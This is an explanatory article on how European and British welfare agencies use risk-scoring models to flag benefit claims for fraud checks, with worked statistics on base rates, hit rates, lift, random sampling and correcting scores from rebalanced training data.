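# Rare fraud, feedback loops and human review in benefit fraud detection algorithms

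## How benefit fraud flagging works

Benefit fraud flagging means choosing which welfare claimants' files an official will check by hand. Some checks still start from an anonymous tip or a caseworker's doubt. Over the past decade or so, several European agencies have also used statistical models that give each claim a risk score, a number that ranks it by how likely it is to have a problem. A claim is flagged if officials select it for investigation because of its score.

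Agencies select which claims to check because they have far more claims than staff. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, pays 13.8 million households a month through its local offices. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), those offices made 31.5 million checks in 2024, but 92% of these were automatic corrections based on data from other bodies. The agency's 700 inspectors made 91,000 checks on site. At that pace, visiting every household once would take them about 150 years. The Netherlands has a similar problem, with six million households receiving income support every month, according to *Aanvragen van Toeslagen* by the Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane. Dienst Toeslagen, the office that pays this support, worked through 250,000 calculations by hand in 2025.

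An agency that is short of staff can still choose how to select whom to check. CNAF plans to compare its model with drawing households at random and with starting from those that receive the most money. Sometimes an agency can also check everyone. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) once required every new claimant of Universal Credit, its largest benefit after the State Pension, to attend an interview before it paid them an advance. The Dutch network of public service agencies asserts in NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026) that effective and efficient service cannot do without automated selection. The network's members use these tools themselves, and their claim raises the question of which alternative they compared them with.

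### Where agencies have used risk scores

In the best-known case, the Dutch benefits agency Dienst Toeslagen ran a risk model on claims for childcare and housing benefit every month from April 2013 to November 2019, and its staff reviewed the claims with the highest scores. Managers shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not meet European data protection law, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of how staff treated the claims the model selected.

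Rotterdam began using a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients in 2017 and put it on hold in mid-2021. Outsiders know this model unusually well because the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file, code and training data.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model for new welfare applications. It used the model on live applications from June to August 2023 and announced in November that it would shelve the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

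Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a system to score parents who claimed temporary parental benefit, which replaces pay when they stay home with a sick child. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* dates the system to 2013. The agency stopped using it in the summer of 2025 and had no plans to bring it back, so the data protection authority, IMY, closed its inquiry (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

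Denmark centralised the payment of pensions, child allowances, housing benefit and other benefits in one authority, Udbetaling Danmark. The authority merges data from public registers and runs models on it. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) cites a 2019 count of about 60 models. The models were still in use when the report was published in November 2024.

CNAF, France's family benefits fund, has scored claimants since the 2010s, according to the court challenge that Amnesty International (2024) published in English. CNAF introduced a rebuilt model in January 2026. By then, 25 organisations were asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the scoring, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

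The British model covers Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people who cannot wait for their first instalment. It scores each request before any money is paid, and staff decide on those it rates as risky, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from December 2025. The model was in use at that time, and in July 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent Parliament an assessment of its effectiveness.

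### Fraud, error and irregularity

The DWP sorts wrong payments by cause, and the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives its definitions:

- Fraud: the claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and officials suspect fraudulent intent. Estimated overpayments in 2025–26 came to £6.8 billion.
- Claimant error: the claimant did the same things, but officials do not believe there was fraudulent intent (£2.0 billion).
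- Official error: the payment was wrong because of an action, a delay or a mistaken assessment by a public authority (£1.1 billion in overpayments, and another £1.2 billion in underpayments).

Under this definition, fraud requires only suspicion, not a court ruling. The line between claimant error and official error is also open to dispute. When claimants misreport income from another benefit, the department sometimes counts this as claimant error even though it already has the correct figure in its records. The auditor thinks those cases should count as official error.

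"Irregularity" is a broader term than "fraud". It covers any wrong payment or rule breach found by a check, whether or not it was intended. Most "fraud" models actually flag irregularities. In Rotterdam's data, the label "fraud" included accidental breaches. CNAF aims nearly all its checks at mistakes in what people declare, and in 2024 only 7% of the checks prompted by its model ended with a finding of fraud. Dienst Toeslagen built its model to find mistaken claims, and a Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model's users had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

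### One claim from application to recorded outcome

A hypothetical mother of two rents a flat, works irregular hours and applies for help with the rent. The steps below come from several agencies, and no agency works exactly this way.

A claimant first declares her income, household and address. Entitlement depends largely on what claimants declare, and some make honest mistakes because the rules are complicated. The agency then compares her declaration with other records, such as payroll data from employers. If her employer reported higher wages than she did, the mismatch can prompt a correction without a risk score.

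If nothing turns up, the software calculates a risk score from the claimant's details. CNAF does this every month for all its claimants, while the British model scores requests for advances in real time.

Agencies differ in how they use the scores to choose cases for investigation. Rotterdam ranked all its recipients and referred people in the top tenth, selecting about 1,000 a year for investigation on average. Amsterdam sent every application with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. If an agency investigates a fixed number of people, the workload stays the same even when irregularities become rarer, and more of the people investigated have done nothing wrong. With a fixed cut-off, the number of investigations can rise without anyone deciding that it should. French inspectors get a ranked list and may depart from it, for instance to plan an efficient round of home visits.

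A flag leads to an investigation, which may be only a letter asking for bank statements or proof of address, or may involve an interview or a home visit. According to accounts Lighthouse Reports collected in Rotterdam, investigators on home visits go through the laundry and count toothbrushes. Payment may be delayed in the meantime. At Dienst Toeslagen, a flag on a new claim held up payment until a caseworker had finished, but people who already received the benefit and had reported a change kept getting the old amount. Swedish parents also waited for payment during checks, as Lighthouse Reports found in *Behind a veil of secrecy, the social security agency deploys discriminatory algorithms* (2024).

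A caseworker then decides whether to leave the benefit unchanged, raise it, cut it or stop it. A quarter of the money that French checks corrected in 2024 was owed to claimants. If the agency has paid the claimant too much, it asks for the difference back. The Dutch office counts a demand as large when it exceeds €500 for housing benefit or €1,000 for childcare benefit, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

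Finally, someone records the result, which in Rotterdam was either "fraud" or "no fraud". Developers may use this label to train the next version of the model. A label is a caseworker's conclusion, which can be wrong, and it exists only for cases that were investigated. For example, Copenhagen took up just 13% of the cases that the Danish data unit flagged, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). The other 87% have no investigation result to learn from.

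### Rules, data matching and trained models

In the simplest systems, people write the rules themselves. Rotterdam has used decision rules since June 2022 to advise staff on whether someone is entitled to benefits, according to the Municipality of Rotterdam's *Rights of Rotterdam residents*. A scorecard is cruder. It gives each characteristic a fixed number of points and adds them up to produce a risk score. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used one called the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet with a script attached. Working as a taxi driver or living in a low-income neighbourhood affected the score. Lighthouse Reports, in *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, found no scientific evidence behind the points. Officials phased the scorecard out nationally in 2020, but some municipalities kept using other software that did the same calculation.

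Data matching compares two records of the same fact, so it can catch only what some register holds. An undeclared wage will show up in payroll data, but a partner who has quietly moved in may not appear in any register. Where the registers are good, matching can reduce the need for a risk score. Försäkringskassan told Computer Weekly that it took its model out of use to assess it against the EU's new AI law, and that it had no plans to restore it because employers now send in absence data. CNAF now fills in claimants' income for them and expects fewer errors as a result, but it intends to move some of the staff time this frees to checks that its model selects.

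The third approach is to train a model on past cases. Developers take files whose outcome they know, and an algorithm finds which combinations of characteristics went with irregularities. Rotterdam's model did this with decision trees. A tree is a short series of questions about a person, such as whether she is under 30 or has lived at her address for less than a year. Each answer sends her down one of two branches until she reaches an end point, a "leaf", which holds a number. One tree sorts people badly, so the algorithm builds a second to correct the errors of the first, a third to correct what remains, and so on. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, each with up to nine questions, and used 315 pieces of information about each person.

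To score someone, the software runs her details through every tree, adds up the leaf values and scales the total to a number between 0 and 1. With three trees and invented leaf values of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the total is 0.4, which the usual scaling formula (the logistic function) turns into about 0.60. This score can be read as a 60% chance of fraud only if the past cases resemble the people being scored, and in Rotterdam they did not. Explaining a particular score is also hard, because the effect of one answer depends on all the others.

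CNAF chose a simpler method, logistic regression, partly because outsiders can follow it. The model estimates how likely a household is to have been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. Each characteristic multiplies the odds by a published factor. In the version for the period before declarations were prefilled, a child over 19 in the household multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a monthly in-work supplement above €250 multiplies them by 2.7. A household with both has about four times the odds of an otherwise identical household with neither. If the household with neither had a 10% risk, the household with both would have a risk of about 31%.

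### Hits and misses in 100 claims

In an invented example, 10 of 100 claims contain an irregularity, and a model flags 24 of the 100. Auditors set out figures like these in a standard table called a confusion matrix.

| | Irregular | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 true positives | 18 false positives | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 false negatives | 72 true negatives | 76 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

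The base rate is the share of all claims that are irregular, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The hit rate, which statisticians call precision, is the share of flagged claims that are irregular, here 6 out of 24, or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that were flagged, here 18 out of 90, or 20%.

People often confuse the last two. In this example, someone whose claim is in order has a one-in-five chance of being flagged, but three in four of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. Both figures are based on the same 18 people, divided in the first case by everyone with a correct claim and in the second by everyone flagged. Agencies may prefer to report the improvement over chance. Random selection would be right 10% of the time, so this model is two and a half times as good. The DWP describes its advances model this way, as around three times more effective than a random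 control group, but that figure alone doesn't show how many flags are wrong.

The numbers also depend on what counts as a hit. If only two of the six irregular claims involved intent, the hit rate for fraud is 2 out of 24, about 8%, with the same model and the same flags. In practice, an agency can fill in only the top row from its investigations. To learn about the four irregular claims in the bottom row, it also has to check some claims that the model did not flag, usually a random sample.

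## Measuring how much fraud and error there is

If 30% of the claims a model flags turn out to be irregular, whether that is a good result depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that are irregular. The model finds irregular claims at fifteen times the rate of random selection if the base rate is 2%, but only about 1.4 times if it is 21%. The British government publishes figures close to both base rates for the same benefit system in 2025–26.

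Agencies sometimes use a selection profile without checking it against a random sample. Sweden's Försäkringskassan refunds employers with high sick-pay costs and uses a profile to decide which refunds staff examine by hand. Most of the examined cases ended in a refusal, and the agency considered its profile accurate. But the most common reason for refusal was that the employer had not answered a request for more information. In *Ersättning för höga sjuklönekostnader* (2023), a Swedish inspectorate found the profile hard to evaluate without random samples. Nobody could tell how many employers would have failed to answer if the agency had chosen them at random.

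### What the percentages count

In October 2026 a minister told the House of Commons in a written answer that benefit fraud stood at 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The answer did not specify what this was a percentage of. According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), 2.2% of the £308.6 billion the department paid out was lost to fraud. The figure is therefore a share of spending, not the share of claimants who commit fraud. Overpayments from claimant error and official error bring the total to 3.2%.

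The share of claims overpaid is much higher than the share of money overpaid. In Universal Credit, 21 in 100 claims were overpaid, compared with 8.5% of the money. If all awards were the same size, about 40% of the money paid on those claims would have been overpayment. In the State Pension, the figures are 2 in 100 claims and 0.2% of the money. The national average combines these two benefits with all the others, so it is the wrong base rate for a model that scores only Universal Credit. It can also change when nobody's behaviour does, because Universal Credit makes up a growing share of spending. The department therefore advises caution when comparing figures over long periods.

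The headline figures for fraud and error leave out some wrong payments. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, the department put overpayments at £660 million. This excluded another £1,030 million paid to people whose needs had eased but who, in the department's view, would not be expected to know that they should report the change. The National Audit Office gives a further £3.7 billion that claimants missed out on through their own mistakes, which the department publishes separately. The statistics also exclude Universal Credit advances, the payments that the British risk model scores, because an advance is not part of the benefit itself. The base rate for judging that model therefore has to come from the department's random control group.

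The share of people who make errors can be higher than the share of applications that contain them. About 900,000 Swedish parents send in nearly five million applications a year for temporary parental allowance. In 2024, 16% of the applications the agency checked at random contained an error. If every parent applied five times and the same parents made errors every time, 16% of parents would have made an error. If errors were instead spread randomly across applications, about 58% would have made at least one.

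Estimates from other countries also need care. Pulitzer Center's *How Denmark's Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare* (2023), an article from a joint investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, puts fraud in France at 0.39% of benefits paid, without saying who made the estimate or how. It also cites an estimate of 0.2% for the Netherlands from the broadcaster RTL. In 2011, the IT company KMD estimated that up to 5% of welfare payments in Denmark were fraudulent, but some academics have criticised that work. Sweden's estimate for 2021 was 4.4% of spending on the benefits covered, but this includes honest mistakes as well as fraud (Försäkringskassan, 2023).

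| Estimate | Share of what | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2.2% | Money paid, all benefits | Suspected fraud |
| UK, 3.2% | Money paid, all benefits | Overpayments from fraud and error |
| UK, 21 in 100 | Universal Credit claims | Any overpayment |
| France, 0.39% | Money paid | Fraud |
| Rotterdam, roughly 21% | Welfare recipients checked at random | Any irregularity |
| Sweden, 4.4% | Money paid, benefits studied | Overpayments, intended or not |

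The French and Rotterdam figures could both be true of the same town, so they don't necessarily conflict over how dishonest claimants are. Say 100 recipients each get €1,000 a month, and checks find something wrong with 21 of them. Two of the 21 have hidden income and receive €200 too much each. The other 19 have made mistakes worth €50 each. Fraud then costs €400 out of €100,000, or 0.4% of the money, while 21% of recipients have an irregularity. An agency that defends its model with the 21% and a critic who attacks it with the 0.4% are citing different quantities.

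The base rate used to judge a hit rate should count whatever investigators record as a hit. If they record any irregularity as a hit, the base rate should be the share of claims with any irregularity. Comparing that hit rate with a fraud rate measured in money makes the model look far better than it is.

### Sweden's two-day rule

Sweden's estimate for temporary parental allowance shows how much a fraud estimate depends on deciding which incorrect claims are fraudulent. The agency decides about three quarters of these cases automatically, relying largely on what the parent reports. It also selects some applications at random before payment, then asks the employer whether the parent was absent and the preschool or school whether the child was.

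Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2023) used 8,320 of these random checks on applications from 2021. Caseworkers found errors in 1,678 of them, or 20.2%. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes these 1,678 as applications with at least one wrongly paid day, which is slightly too strong because the error was less than a day in 513 of them. Another 1,062 were wrong by one to three days, and 103 by four days or more. In total, 14% of the sampled applications were wrong by at least a full day.

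The agency converted this into money by counting days. Parents in the sample had claimed 17,557 days, of which 2,313 (13.2%) were wrong. Applying that rate to the 9.25 million days paid that year, at SEK 1,076 a day, gives SEK 1,312 million. Adding smaller risks and the agency's own mistakes brings the total to SEK 1,394 million, or 13.8% of what the benefit cost.

The estimate so far rests on checks against outside records, but the split between intentional and unintentional errors does not. Caseworkers did not establish whether a parent had meant to deceive. The agency classed an error as intentional if the parent had wrongly applied for at least two days. That made 414 of the 1,678 faulty applications intentional, just under a quarter. Because these involved more days, they accounted for 58% of the total amount in error, about SEK 755 million. In Försäkringskassan's *Bidragsbrott* (2025),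 a report on benefit crime, the agency puts the cost of intentional errors at around SEK 800 million and says they should be regarded as suspected crimes.

Lighthouse Reports applied a cut-off of four days to the same caseworker findings, and the share of faulty applications that counted as fraud fell to just over 6%. The estimated cost of fraud fell less sharply, because the 103 applications that still counted as fraud contain a quarter of all the wrong days. At the same daily rate, fraud would cost about SEK 330 million, less than half the agency's figure.

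The rule can also go wrong in either direction. It counts a parent who knowingly claims a single day while at work as honest, and one who misunderstands the form and repeats the mistake for a week while their child has chickenpox as a fraudster. The sample has no information on which error is more common, so it can't be used to judge whether two days is too strict or too lenient.

Försäkringskassan defends the assumption as at least explicit, which it calls a strength compared with its earlier method. This defence has some merit, because anyone can test the assumption by replacing two days with four, while outsiders cannot rerun the judgements used in the earlier study. In that study, *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019), a member of staff reviewed 257 faulty applications from 1,013 random checks and judged 154 of them (60%) to be suspected fraud. Not responding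 when told of an error counted as a sign of intent, while errors were treated as ordinary mistakes if the parent got in touch. A parent who was ashamed, busy or a poor reader of Swedish could easily have been counted as showing intent.

The comparison also makes it harder to accuse the agency of picking two days to inflate the problem, because the share of faulty applications it classed as intentional fell from 60% to 25%, while the share of the money stayed about the same. The agency was explicit about its cut-off, but it has not given evidence that two wrong days indicate intent. When Lighthouse Reports asked why it had chosen two, it refused to answer, saying this would "make it easier for those who want to commit fraud". That reason is hard to accept, since the agency had already published the rule. The estimate also had practical consequences. Lighthouse Reports found that the agency's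 claims of large-scale fraud were one of the main justifications for its use of risk scoring and for the secrecy around it.

The SEK 800 million figure is also becoming outdated. The share of randomly checked applications with an error fell from 25% in 2019 to 16% in 2024, according to the agency's 2025 report. The agency credits a simpler application process and better checks, and says a publicity campaign in autumn 2024 probably explains part of the latest fall. It does not know whether fraud has also fallen. Whatever its cause, the drop matters when auditing a model. A model with a 32% hit rate in both years would have done 1.3 times as well as random selection in 2019 and twice as well in 2024, without improving.

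### Why convictions understate fraud

Court results seem a firmer measure, since a court has to establish intent. Lighthouse Reports found that in 2022 Försäkringskassan's investigators examined 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in temporary parental allowance and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, of which 166 were convictions and 83 were plea bargains, or 24% in total. Lighthouse Reports concludes that these data cast serious doubt on the agency's claim that intentional cheating is widespread.

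Conviction figures show that most suspicions never become proven offences, but they are much weaker evidence of how many parents cheat. Under the two-day rule, 5% of the sampled applications were classed as intentionally wrong. The agency made 4.6 million decisions on this benefit in 2021, which implies roughly 230,000 such applications a year. Investigators looked at 5,520 cases, so even if every one had ended in a conviction, the courts would have confirmed only about 2% of the estimate. A low number of convictions is therefore to be expected whether the estimate is right or ten times too high.

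Some guilty people also escape conviction at each stage of the process. Someone has to select the application and find enough evidence to refer it, and the police need time to take it on. *Felaktiga utbetalningar av assistansersättning* (2022), a Swedish inspectorate's report on a disability benefit, found that police had limited resources for investigating suspected benefit crime. Prosecutors then have to prove intent, which is difficult when the false statement is a ticked box about one afternoon. A conviction count is therefore too low, while a day count can be too high, because neither directly measures what the parent intended.

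The amount of wrong payments an agency detects has a similar problem. In 2025 Försäkringskassan detected 10,920 wrong payments of temporary parental allowance, and its repayment decisions that year totalled SEK 86 million, about 6% of the amount it estimated for 2021. The agency notes that the number it detects depends on which checks it makes and how extensive they are.

The British department faces the same gap and warns against comparing the two kinds of figure. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) describes its estimates as "not a measure of proven fraud". A criminal case needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the statistics use a lower standard, which can overstate fraud. If a claimant does not send the evidence a reviewer asks for and the department ends the claim, the department assumes fraud in its statistics. Staff look at these cases again after four months.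 Until recently, people who came back to Universal Credit could restart their payments without further checks, so the assumed fraud stayed in the figures. The department now asks them for the missing evidence first and removes the assumed fraud if the evidence checks out. This change alone reduced the Universal Credit fraud estimate for 2024–25 by £130 million.

The share of claims with any irregularity is a more reliable starting point than the share that are fraudulent. Analysts can then give a range for how many of the irregularities were intentional and state the assumptions behind each end.

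### Drawing a random sample

To draw a random sample, an agency first lists every claim the model could score, including those it has already flagged. Leaving out the flagged ones would remove many of the irregular claims and make the estimated base rate too low. A random number generator then picks claims from the list. It is best to spread the draw over a full year, as the 2019 Swedish study did to avoid seasonal variation.

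The agency can give claims different chances of selection, as long as it knows each claim's chance and corrects for it. The British department draws a separate sample for each benefit, ranging from 1,198 claims for Disability Living Allowance to 3,998 for Universal Credit, and combines the results.

Investigators should then check the random claims exactly as they check the flagged ones, ideally without knowing which is which. If flagged claimants get a home visit and the others get a letter, some of the difference in what investigators find will come from the visit.

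How precise the result is depends mainly on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the population. The British sample of 13,043 claims covers about 0.05% of claims in payment for the benefits it measures. For a base rate p and n checks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 checks and a base rate of 2%, an agency should expect to find about 20 irregular claims. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1.1% to 2.9%. A model with a hit rate of 10% might therefore be from three and a half to nine times as good as chance.

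| Checks | Expected irregular claims at 2% | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | ±0.9 |
| 4,000 | 80 | ±0.4 |
| 16,000 | 320 | ±0.2 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. That is hard for a city like Rotterdam, where even a thousand random checks would equal the number of investigations its model prompted in a year. An agency can spread the sample over several years or include random checks among its other investigations, as Försäkringskassan did. Of 6,129 applications in a dataset of its 2017 investigations, 1,047 were chosen at random and the rest by the model.

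More common problems are easier to measure. The 2019 Swedish study found errors in 25.4% of 1,013 applications, with a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. That margin is wider than in the 2% example, but it is only about a tenth of the estimate rather than nearly half. The formula is also less accurate for rare outcomes because it assumes that sampling errors are symmetrical around the estimate. For 20 cases in 1,000, the Wilson interval, which is better suited to small counts, gives a range of about 1.3% to 3.1%. If a quarter of those 20 cases involve intent, only five are fraud, which is too few for a useful estimate of the fraud rate.

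The formula also assumes that each check is independent. This assumption fails if the agency samples applications but counts days, because days within one application tend to be right or wrong together. Försäkringskassan acknowledges that it did not adjust for this and that its interval, SEK 1,262 to 1,361 million, may be too narrow.

A margin of error does not account for cases that the check misses. Employers can confirm an absence, but self-employed parents have no employer to ask, and a call to the preschool cannot show whether a child who stayed home was ill. For such reasons, the agency said in its 2019 study that its estimate was too low. An earlier randomised experiment, reported in *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), used a method designed to uncover more of this hidden use and estimated excess use at 22.5% of the benefit's cost.

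Claimants who don't reply to investigators can affect the estimate more than sampling error does. Suppose that in 1,000 random checks investigators find 20 irregular claims, and 30 claimants never reply. The base rate is 2% if all 30 of those claims were in order and 5% if none were. An agency that counts non-replies as fraud will report the 5%, so it should publish both figures along with the number of claimants who did not reply.

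## Working out how many flagged people did nothing wrong

Before it sends any letters, an agency can estimate how many of its flags will be wrong. It needs three numbers: the base rate, p; the share of irregular claims the model flags, s; and the false positive rate, f, which is the share of correct claims the model flags.

Suppose there are N claims. Np of them are irregular, and the model flags sNp of those. The other N(1 − p) claims are correct, and the model flags fN(1 − p) of those. Dividing the irregular claims flagged by all the claims flagged cancels out N, which leaves:

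hit rate = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose 2% of 10,000 claimants have irregular claims, and a model flags 80% of irregular claims and 10% of correct ones. It flags 160 of the 200 irregular claims and 980 of the 9,800 correct ones. About 14% of these 1,140 flags are right, so about six in seven of the people flagged have a correct claim.

If 20% of claims are irregular, the model flags 1,600 of the 2,000 irregular claims and 800 of the 8,000 correct ones, so two-thirds of the flagged claims are irregular. This share is higher because irregular claims are more common, even though the model is the same.

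| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |

When the fraud rate rises from 1% to 10%, the number of people wrongly flagged falls only slightly, because at least 90% of claims are correct at either rate, while the number of people correctly flagged rises tenfold.

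The same formula is easier to use as odds, meaning the number of right flags for every wrong one:

right flags : wrong flags = (s / f) × (p / (1 − p))

Here s / f is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. At a base rate of 2%, the odds that a claim is irregular are 2 to 98 before flagging and 16 to 98 after it. At a base rate of 20%, they rise from 20 to 80 to 160 to 80, or 2 to 1. Developers can try to raise s / f, but the base rate depends on the claims. With a ratio of 8, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than one claim in nine is irregular.

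At a 2% base rate, reducing false positives would improve this model's hit rate more than catching more irregular claims. If the model caught every irregular claim instead of 80%, its hit rate would rise only from 14% to 17%. Halving the false positive rate to 5% instead would raise it to 25%. For half the flagged claims to be irregular, the model could flag no more than about 1.6% of correct claims.

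Some people behind the "right" flags have done nothing wrong either, because an irregularity can be the agency's own mistake.

### Why "90% accurate" says little

Accuracy is the share of all claims that a model sorts correctly. At a base rate of 2%, the model above correctly flags 160 claims and correctly leaves 8,820 unflagged. It therefore sorts 8,980 of 10,000 claims correctly, or about 90%. Someone could truthfully call it 90% accurate even though 86% of its flags are wrong.

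A rule that never flags anyone would be 98% accurate on the same claims. At a base rate of 20%, two flags in three are right, yet the model's accuracy falls slightly, to 88%. Accuracy depends mostly on how many correct claims the model leaves alone, because correct claims far outnumber incorrect ones.

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve can also make a model look better than it is. It plots the share of irregular claims caught against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. Developers often summarise it by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen irregular claim scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A model that catches 80% of irregular claims at a false positive rate of 10% will typically have an area of 0.85 or more, which looks good.

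Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on the base rate, so the curve is the same whether 2% or 20% of claims are irregular. This makes it useful for comparing how well models rank claims in different places. But if 2% of 10,000 claims are irregular, each percentage point on the horizontal axis means 98 people wrongly flagged, and there are only 200 irregular claims to find. Most of the curve describes cut-offs that would flag too many people for any agency to use.

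Two models can have the same area under the ROC curve but very different hit rates at a given cut-off. For example, when each has flagged 49 correct claims, one might have found 80 irregular claims and the other 10, giving hit rates of 62% and 17%, even though the weaker model catches up at looser cut-offs. An auditor should therefore ask for the hit rate at the cut-off the agency uses. A precision–recall curve plots the hit rate against the share of irregular claims caught at every cut-off, but it has to be drawn at the real base rate.

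### The ceiling set by capacity

Many agencies decide how many claims they can check and then take that many from the top of the ranking. This limits the hit rate, however good the model is. If 2% of 10,000 claims are irregular and the agency flags 10%, it flags 1,000 claims when only 200 are irregular. Even with a perfect ranking, 800 of the flags are wrong and the hit rate is 20%.

The hit rate cannot exceed the base rate divided by the share of claims flagged. This limit matters only when the agency flags more claims than are irregular. Rotterdam referred people in the top tenth of its ranking, and about 21% of recipients checked at random had an irregularity. A perfect model could therefore have been right every time, so the limit does not explain Rotterdam's wrong flags.

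Where the ceiling does apply, an agency may gain more from checking fewer claims than from buying a better model. An agency that flags 10% of claims at a 2% base rate and has a hit rate of 14% is already catching 70% of all irregular claims. Even a perfect ranking would raise the hit rate only to 20%. Checking only the 200 highest-scoring claims might raise it more, but would miss some irregular claims further down the ranking.

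### Lift over random selection

Lift is the hit rate divided by the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, the example model has a lift of 7, since 14% is seven times 2%. At a base rate of 20%, its lift is only 3.3, although far more of its flags are right. No model can have a lift above 5 at that base rate, because five times 20% is 100%. Comparing the lifts of two agencies with different base rates is therefore a poor way to judge whose model is better.

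The Department for Work and Pensions put the lift of its advances model at 2.9 in 2024–25, measured against a comparison sample. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, acknowledged that the department had no formal random programme to measure the share of advance requests that are fraudulent. A lift of 2.9 would mean that about 3% of flagged requests were fraudulent if the share among all requests were 1%, and about 15% if it were 5%.

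The estimated number of people affected depends on the base rate. According to Schofield, staff rejected around 7,000 requests over three years after the model had marked them as high risk. If the lift was the same throughout, the model would have wrongly flagged about 234,000 requests at a base rate of 1%, or about 41,000 at 5%. The department withholds the number of flags, which would show how many were wrong.

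The department also describes the comparison ambiguously. It says the sample combines random high-risk and random low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the model's hit rate, so the lift could not exceed 2. A lift of 2.9 is possible if "equal proportions" means that staff drew the same percentage of each group, or if analysts reweighted the results afterwards. An auditor would need to know which of these the department did.

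Lift can also mislead if the agency measures the error rate among reviewed claims differently from the rate among all claims. Under Targeted Case Review, a large programme of checks on existing Universal Credit claims, staff found that 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect. In the random sample behind the department's annual statistics, 24% were incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a lift of 0.83, which would be worse than choosing claims at random.

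The department objects that its random checks and targeted reviews are hard to compare. The random checks count any payment that is wrong by 10p or more, whereas the targeted reviews look for larger errors. The objection is reasonable, and it means nobody can tell from these two figures whether the targeting works. Applying the targeted reviews' threshold to the random cases would give a usable comparison.

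### Scores from training data with too much fraud in it

Rare outcomes are hard for a model to learn from. If 2% of the training cases are irregular, an algorithm can do well on many measures by predicting that every claim is correct. Developers often respond by discarding correct cases until the two groups are equal in size, or by giving the irregular cases extra weight.

Young, Himmelreich and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance*, gave rare outcomes extra weight in models trained on 16 years of American audit data. Their best model then found considerably more of these outcomes, especially underpayments, but a larger share of its predictions of them were wrong. It also got worse at recognising overpayments and error-free claims. Training on invented cases that resembled the rare ones had the same effects, but smaller.

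Rebalancing also makes every score too high. A model trained on data in which half the cases are irregular scores claims as if half of them were irregular, even when an agency uses it where 7% are. The order of the scores doesn't change, so an agency that checks the top 1,000 will pick the same people. But an agency that flags everyone above a fixed score will flag far more people than it expects, and a caseworker who sees the score will think the suspicion is stronger than it is.

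The correction replaces the odds in the training data with the odds in the real population. If t is the share of irregular cases in the training data:

true odds = score odds × (p / (1 − p)) ÷ (t / (1 − t))

When the training data is split half and half, t / (1 − t) is 1 and can be left out of the formula. A score of 0.56, Amsterdam's cut-off for an investigation, looks like a slightly better than even chance.

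1. The score odds are 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27.
2. If the true rate is 7%, the real odds before scoring are 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075.
3. Multiplying gives 0.096, and converting back to a probability, 0.096 / 1.096, gives about 9%.

So a claim with a score of 0.56 would be only slightly riskier than average. A score of 0.50 would mean average risk, 7%, and an irregularity would be as likely as not at a score of 0.93. The result depends heavily on the true rate of irregularities. If that rate is 2%, a score of 0.56 means a risk of about 2.5%, and if it is 20%, the risk is about 24%.

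The correction assumes that the scores are accurate for the training mix, so that 56% of training-type cases with a score of 0.56 really are irregular. Models built from decision trees often need an extra adjustment before their scores meet this condition. The correction also assumes that the true rate covers the same kind of irregularity as the training labels.

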